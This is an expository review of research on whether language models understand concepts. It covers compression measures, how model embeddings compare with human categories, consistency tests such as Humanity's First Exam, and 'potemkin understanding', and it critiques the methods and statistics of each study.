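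The amount of training text per parameter may explain this better than model size does. The larger Pythia model was trained on about 43 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on about 210. The two small models that never approached the limit, OLMo2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B, were trained on about 4,000 and 6,500. Perhaps a model doesn't start to compress until it has been trained on enough text, and can't compress well after too much for its size. The researchers suggest something similar, but four models trained on different data aren't enough to establish it.

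"Optimal" compression also has a limited meaning here. It is measured by the ratio I(y;h)/I(x;h), which is 1 when everything a model keeps about the text so far also helps to predict what follows. A model that keeps 0.010 units about the current token and 0.009 about the next one has a ratio of 0.9. It scores higher than a model that keeps 0.10 and 0.08, which has a ratio of 0.8, although it keeps much less of the information needed for prediction. About 0.7 units are available on this scale, and no model kept more than 0.15. A high ratio is therefore evidence of minimality but not of sufficiency.

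### Compression and benchmark scores

The researchers then compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations with the combined score, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the researchers measured in the model | Correlation with combined score |
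|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that scored higher also devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to its context. Some of the apparent compression may be a change in what the model stores, as in the example of the two kinds of bank.

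The researchers measured the ratio on ordinary web text, not on the benchmark questions. The correlation therefore shows that a general property of a model's representations gives some indication of how well it does on the benchmarks. This could help engineers choose between versions of a model without running every test.

The correlation can't show that compression causes the better scores. Developers with better data or training methods might produce models that compress more and score higher, even if neither leads to the other. The paper also reports correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but not for data quality. Models in the same family also tend to share data and methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would.

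Changing compression within a single model gives better evidence of causation. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a training method that alternates between memorising and compressing. In GPT-2, the method halved a measure of the representations' entropy and improved prediction by 4.8%. In a multiplication task, it improved generalisation to unfamiliar problems by 35%. These results suggest that compression can help, although GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and alternating between phases may have effects besides compression.

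Even a causal link would not settle which information a model should keep. The ratio had almost no correlation with scores on the instruction-following test (0.07), while information about people's preferences had a correlation of 0.39. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says it is unclear what should count as relevant for a general-purpose model. It also cites evidence that late layers still hold a lot of information, partly because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that carries earlier information forward. For a model that people use for almost anything, choosing a task family is at least as hard as it was for the drivers.

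### Robins, penguins and furniture

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human concepts, using data from three psychological studies of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash.

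The researchers tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words, either from the input layer or from hidden layers while the model processed a sentence like "This is a robin." They couldn't test closed models such as Claude because the developers don't release the embeddings.

Shani and colleagues tested whether the embeddings fall into human categories by grouping them with *k-means*, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the group with the nearest centre. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model built to represent text rather than generate it, reached 0.60,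 as high as models a hundred times larger.

The models' groups clearly match human categories better than chance, but it is hard to say by how much. None of the input-layer scores that an appendix lists for individual language models is above 0.3, which is difficult to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

The match on typicality was much weaker. If a model's embeddings reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models that generate text, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that separated the categories best usually did worse on typicality than the input layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also found weak correlations with the same ratings, varying around zero from one category to another.

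Some of this mismatch may come from how the embeddings were constructed. Models split many words into pieces, and Shani and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the pieces. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) reports that under such averaging, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "crowbar" were birds, because one of its pieces is "crow". Shani and colleagues found that differences in how models split words don't explain the differences between the models' scores, but that comparison would not reveal an error that affects all the models. An embedding could also encode typicality in some way other than its similarity to the category's name, so a low correlation doesn't show that a model has no information about typicality.

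### What a category saves and what it loses

If four birds (robin, sparrow, swallow and penguin) and two other animals (seal and walrus) are all equally common, specifying one of the six takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Saying only whether the animal is a bird takes 0.92 bits on average, which is 1.67 fewer, but the listener no longer knows which bird it is. A listener who has to guess whether the bird can swim will guess that it can't, because three of the four can't, and will be wrong about the penguin.

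Shani and colleagues combine the saving and the loss in one number:

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits that the category C provides about the item X. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. Its weight, β, is set to 1. A lower L counts as more efficient.

Suppose a model's embeddings place the six animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the swallow at 2, the penguin at 6, the seal at 7 and the walrus at 8. K-means with two groups would put the penguin with the seal and the walrus. The last two columns show the average uncertainty that remains about two simple questions once the group is known.

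| Groups | Bits kept | Distortion | L | Bits missing on "Does it lay eggs?" | Bits missing on "Does it swim?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each animal separately | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Birds; seal and walrus | 0.92 | 3.54 | 4.46 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Robin, sparrow and swallow; penguin, seal and walrus | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.46 | 0 |
| All six together | 0 | 9.67 | 9.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the human category of birds is much less efficient than the group that k-means finds. But the human category is enough to answer the question about eggs perfectly, while the k-means group can be used to answer the question about swimming. L depends only on distances in the embedding, so it doesn't measure how useful a group is for either question.

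It also adds bits to squared distances, so the result depends on the scale of the embeddings. If all the distances in the example were ten times smaller, L would be 0.95 for the human categories and 1.01 for the k-means groups, which reverses their order. Changing β has the same effect as changing the scale. Shani and colleagues examined how the balance between the two terms shifts with β, but their main comparison uses β = 1.

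### Are people less efficient?

The k-means groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups that Shani and colleagues tried. They conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" representations because these support flexible reasoning. On this reading, people's concepts are less compact because they are used for a wider family of tasks. For example, someone who knows that a penguin is a bird can expect it to have feathers and lay eggs, even if it looks and moves more like a seal.

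The alternative is that the measure leaves out what matters, and the way Shani and colleagues applied it strongly supports this reading. K-means chooses its groups to minimize distortion in the model's own embeddings, and the researchers then scored the human categories in those same embeddings. With the same number of groups, human categories can't have less distortion than the best possible grouping, even if the embeddings are nearly random. They could have a lower L only if they kept few enough bits to make up the difference.

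The groups also come from the researchers' analysis, not from the model. A model whose embeddings for penguins and seals are close together still has a separate embedding for each, so the result doesn't show that the model has discarded the difference or that it stores less than a person does.

Human categories compress concepts well when researchers use human judgements to measure how much meaning is lost. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) studied the names people gave to pictures of 192 household containers. They estimated how similar people find the containers from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted them into piles, and compared these similarities with the names that other people gave. The names had an inefficiency of 0.16 in Dutch and 0.18 in French, where 0 is the theoretical optimum. When the researchers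 kept the same pattern of naming but shuffled the containers, the average inefficiency was 0.29 for Dutch and 0.31 for French. The real names in each language were more efficient than all 10,000 of their shuffled versions. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, that colour names are nearly optimal across languages.

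People therefore look inefficient on a scale derived from a model's embeddings but efficient on scales derived from human perception, so it is hard to accept that human concepts are less compact in general. The claim also conflicts with the view of Queloz and Beckmann, who expect human understanding to be simpler than a network's because people need to explain things to others. Their examples are theories rather than everyday categories, so both views could be right about their own cases.

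### Tests on newer models

Experiments that compare models with people give the first reading some support. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name 330 colours. Many models drew fewer distinctions than English speakers do, as they would if they compressed too much. But larger models trained to follow instructions usually came closer to English, with Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B the closest.

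Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether the models were only repeating what they had read about colour. They gave a model a few colours with made-up names and asked it to name all 330. They then used some of its answers as the examples for the next round, and so on. In an earlier, similar experiment, people gradually turned random names into efficient systems. The models did too, but most ended up with very simple systems. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of simple and complex systems that people produce. Oversimplification therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

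*The One-Word Census* (2026) reports a different kind of narrowness in 105 models. Researchers asked each model to name a member of a category, such as a fruit, and took its most frequent answer. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. Orange was the first answer of 14% of people asked for a fruit, but it made up only 3 of 828 answers from models. People and models were tested differently, and taking only each model's most frequent answer hides some of its variety. The census also measures only outputs, so a model that never names an orange may still represent oranges in as much detail as apples.

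### Do the two studies conflict?

*Learning is Forgetting* and the study by Shani and colleagues measure different things, although at first sight they seem to disagree about efficient compression. The first appears to present it as a sign of a better model, and the second as a way in which models fall short of people.

| | *Learning is Forgetting* | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the compression applies to | Tokens in running text | Single words, mostly nouns |
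| What counts as relevant | Information about the text that follows | Closeness in the model's embeddings |
| Who or what forms the groups | The model, through training | K-means, after training |
| Standard of comparison | A theoretical limit | Human categories |

A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, it might keep only what helps it predict text, but arrange its embeddings so that the distance between a bird's name and "bird" is only weakly related to how typical that bird is.

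The studies seem to disagree most directly about performance. Shani and colleagues found no significant relationship between L and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 13 models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). That is too few models to support their conclusion that efficient compression doesn't predict ability. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so it easily includes −0.52, which would be as strong a relationship as the 0.52 in *Learning is Forgetting*. The sign is negative because a lower L means more efficient compression.

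## Language models given reworded questions

Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' embeddings. The researchers who tested the taxi models could compare them with a street map, but nobody can specify a correct internal representation of irony, even with access to a model's embeddings. For much of what language models do, the practical method is therefore to change a question in a controlled way and infer from the answers how the model stores what it knows.

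Suppose a model correctly answers that Tom, who has 3 apples and buys 4 more, now has 7. An investigator can replace Tom with Ana and the apples with pears, which should not change the answer, or have Tom buy 5 apples, which should raise it by one. If the answers change with the numbers but not with the names, the model probably has something like a rule for adding quantities. If a new name changes the answer, the original answer depended on details of the wording. Elazar and colleagues ran such tests with paraphrased facts in 2021, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did so with altered problems in 2024, but the models they tested are long out of date.

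### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The Google researchers began with social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They used these and other sources to choose which basic skills to test, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if it tested a single skill and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that it would be absurd for a leading model to fail it.

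The researchers grouped each question they kept with three variants to form a family of four. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, without web search or code. The researchers keep 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

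The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. But they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to answer all 16 questions in a family correctly. If Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would pass 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the families and fail about 41 of the 136. It failed only about ten, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. In those, it got roughly 29% of the answers wrong, or four or five out of 16.

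Four wrong answers in a family could mean that the model got one picture wrong four times, or that it got each of the four questions wrong once. In the first case, a change that should be irrelevant affects the model's answers. In the second, the model handles all the variants alike but unreliably. The family score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the results for each question.

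The score also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the score of any of the five best models. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would pass only 21% of the families. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so a real person would do better, but a fair comparison would require people to answer the variants repeatedly as well.

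### Errors of perception

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Since 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, models went wrong about twice as often on those as on questions with text alone. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture before it began to reason.

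Other tests give similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak on its 2,876 visual questions, which are designed so that they can't be answered from background knowledge or the question's text alone. On text, the gap between models and people has narrowed or closed. The human average on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, was 83.7%, but this is based on only nine people. The SimpleBench website listed Claude Fable at 81.9% and has since crossed out the claim that people outperform every model.

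A short-sighted person who miscounts the mugs may still understand counting. Under the criterion, the problem is sufficiency, because the information needed for the answer never reached the part of the system that counts. An investigator could check for this problem in a model by describing the picture to it in words. If the model then answers correctly, the fault was in how it read the picture.

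But some of the errors about positions and paths may come from a failure to represent relations rather than from poor vision. To follow a path through a picture, a model has to represent which segments connect to which, and the criterion's structure requirement is about representing such relations.

Sometimes the test is at fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

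### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues changed the task from defining a concept to using it, rather than rewording a question. Their argument for why a few questions are enough to test a person uses two definitions. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that any interpretation a human might hold must be f* if it agrees with f* on S.

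Suppose people hold only three views about haiku: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem counts. Anyone who says that a 5-8-5 poem isn't a haiku must then hold the first view, which is correct, so this question is a keystone. But a machine that answers "no" to every poem also gets it right. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but interprets the concept incorrectly.

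Under this strict definition, a model that mislabels one poem in a thousand has potemkin understanding, just like the machine that always says "no". The researchers therefore measured how often models that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it.

Besides producing and editing examples, the models had to judge whether given examples fitted a concept. These examples were poems from competitions held after the models' training, game theory examples written by economics students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases. The models got about 27% of the judgements wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

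A model might fail because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. Two newer models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves far less often, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% of cases and o3-mini in 1.5%.

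Another procedure gave quite different results. Each model answered a question from MMLU, wrote five related questions, answered those, and then marked its own answers. It also marked some answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. o3-mini's marks differed from the expected marks in 33% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the least consistent models in the first procedure, had the lowest rate, 18%.

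Mancoridis and colleagues regard these rates as a lower limit on misunderstanding. If the marking conflicts with the answer, at least one of them is wrong, and if both are wrong, they can agree and the mistakes go uncounted. However, a mistake in marking need not come from misunderstanding the concept. In their example, Claude answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins. This is correct, since they share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marks the answer wrong. It may know what a third cousin is and have miscounted the generations.

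The researchers also discuss two objections to their main test. One is that a single definition is too little to show that even a person understands. They therefore looked at cases in which a model had also judged several examples correctly, and checked whether it got ten more right. The earlier successes made this only modestly more likely. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time would miss it in 40% of cases. If the model's mistakes were random, earlier successes wouldn't improve its chances.

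The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with human scores. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for psychological biases, where they needed a majority of experts to decide whether some of the models' answers were right.

Current models do well on SimpleBench and make fewer mistakes on the text questions in Humanity's First Exam than on the picture questions. But neither test requires a model to define a concept before using it, so they don't show whether the gap between defining concepts and using them has closed.

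### Five signs of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as having a model of how a subject's parts are related, and they list five signs that someone has such a model. The two main tests cover these signs unevenly.

| Sign | Defining and using concepts | Easy questions with variants |
|---|---|---|
| Principled explanation: stating the principles behind something | Definitions only | Not tested |
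| Accurate prediction of new data | Only loosely, by judging new examples | Only loosely, by answering new questions |
| Success on hard, unfamiliar cases | Not tested | Questions are easy for people, though chosen because some model failed |
| Handling counterfactuals: saying what would happen if things were different | Partly, by changing an example so that it fits a concept or stops fitting | Two of 136 families, which also cover cause and effect |
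| Patterned error: mistakes that reflect the limits of one's assumptions | Whether the model contradicts itself | Which skills the mistakes involve |

Queloz and Beckmann call these signs fallible. They work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show all of them consistently without the right kind of mental model. The qualification matters for machines because language models from 2024 often couldn't use concepts they had defined correctly.

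Patterns in a model's errors also need careful interpretation. Most of the mistakes in Humanity's First Exam involve pictures, but a pattern that comes from misreading pictures is weak evidence about the assumptions a model uses once it knows what the pictures show.

These tests cover explanation and counterfactuals least, although an earlier scale ranked them highest. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) builds on Wilkenfeld's manipulability account to distinguish five levels of understanding an algorithm: running it on simple cases, showing each step, writing it as code, explaining or illustrating why it works, and working out what happens when something changes. Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could pass the first three.

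One of their top-level questions is about Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The question is whether doubling the larger number always adds a division. It doesn't, because 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one. Somebody who can only run the method might never think to look for a counterexample.

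### Reading a pass and a failure

How much a result reveals about storage depends on how often models with different kinds of storage would produce it. Suppose a model that has a rule passes 90% of the families in some test, and a model that relies on remembered cases passes 45%. A pass is then twice as likely from the first model, and a failure is 5.5 times as likely from the second. These ratios change if the models misread pictures or remember more cases:

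| Situation | Passes with a rule | Passes from memory | A pass favours the rule by | A failure favours memory by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 90% | 45% | 2 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Both models misread a third of the pictures | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 |
| Text questions, but memory covers far more cases | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Misreading makes a failure much less informative but doesn't change what a pass shows. Random slips have the same effect if they spoil both models' answers equally often. Most of the mistakes in Humanity's First Exam were visual, so they are weak evidence that the models' knowledge is badly organised. Wide memorisation mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the exact answers, but an enormous training text may still include many similar cases.

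In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem of memorisation with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations, while EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

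If the table has entries only for whole seconds, it can't answer a question about 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But a table with an entry for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds needs only 1,000 entries and would pass any number of such questions. Moving the fall to the Moon is a better test. With the Moon's value for g, EQUATION gives 5.1 metres, but every entry in the table is wrong. Questions about changed circumstances therefore distinguish a rule from a large memory better than new versions of familiar questions do. They still aren't decisive, because somebody could add a second table for the Moon.

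Giving the same answer to every version of a question isn't always a sign of good organisation. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people on survey questions, which ask for opinions rather than knowledge. People gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the models did so every time. Repeating identical questions would not have revealed the inconsistency in the ninth model, Scout. It gave the same answer to identical personality questions about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on 21% of questions that described opposite traits.

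### System, target and relation

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. To decide what a test supports, they ask for the system, the target and the relation to be specified. The system might be language models in general, one trained model, a trained model with tools, or a model and a person working together. The target might be English grammar or falling objects. The relation might consist of having an ability, such as answering correctly, or having a suitable internal model. Some accounts add that the system must have acquired the ability or internal model in the right way, or that it must have conscious experience.

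Humanity's First Exam supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without web search or code, can consistently answer about 92% of these families of simple questions. The claim that language models don't understand counting is different in three ways. It is about a whole class of systems rather than one trained model, counting in general rather than counting objects in pictures, and something inside the model rather than an ability. Even allowing Astra to write code would make it a different system that might count better.

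Mancoridis and colleagues similarly infer from what models can do that the models contain conflicting representations of the same concept. If understanding is an ability, a model that can't recognise a slant rhyme lacks part of it, whatever its internal structure. But if understanding requires an internal model, the failure is only indirect evidence, because an error in reading the question or a random slip could also explain it.

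Tamir and Shech's criterion combines both relations. Tests with reworded questions measure its behavioural factor directly, but give only indirect evidence about the other two factors, relevance and organisation, which concern what the system stores.
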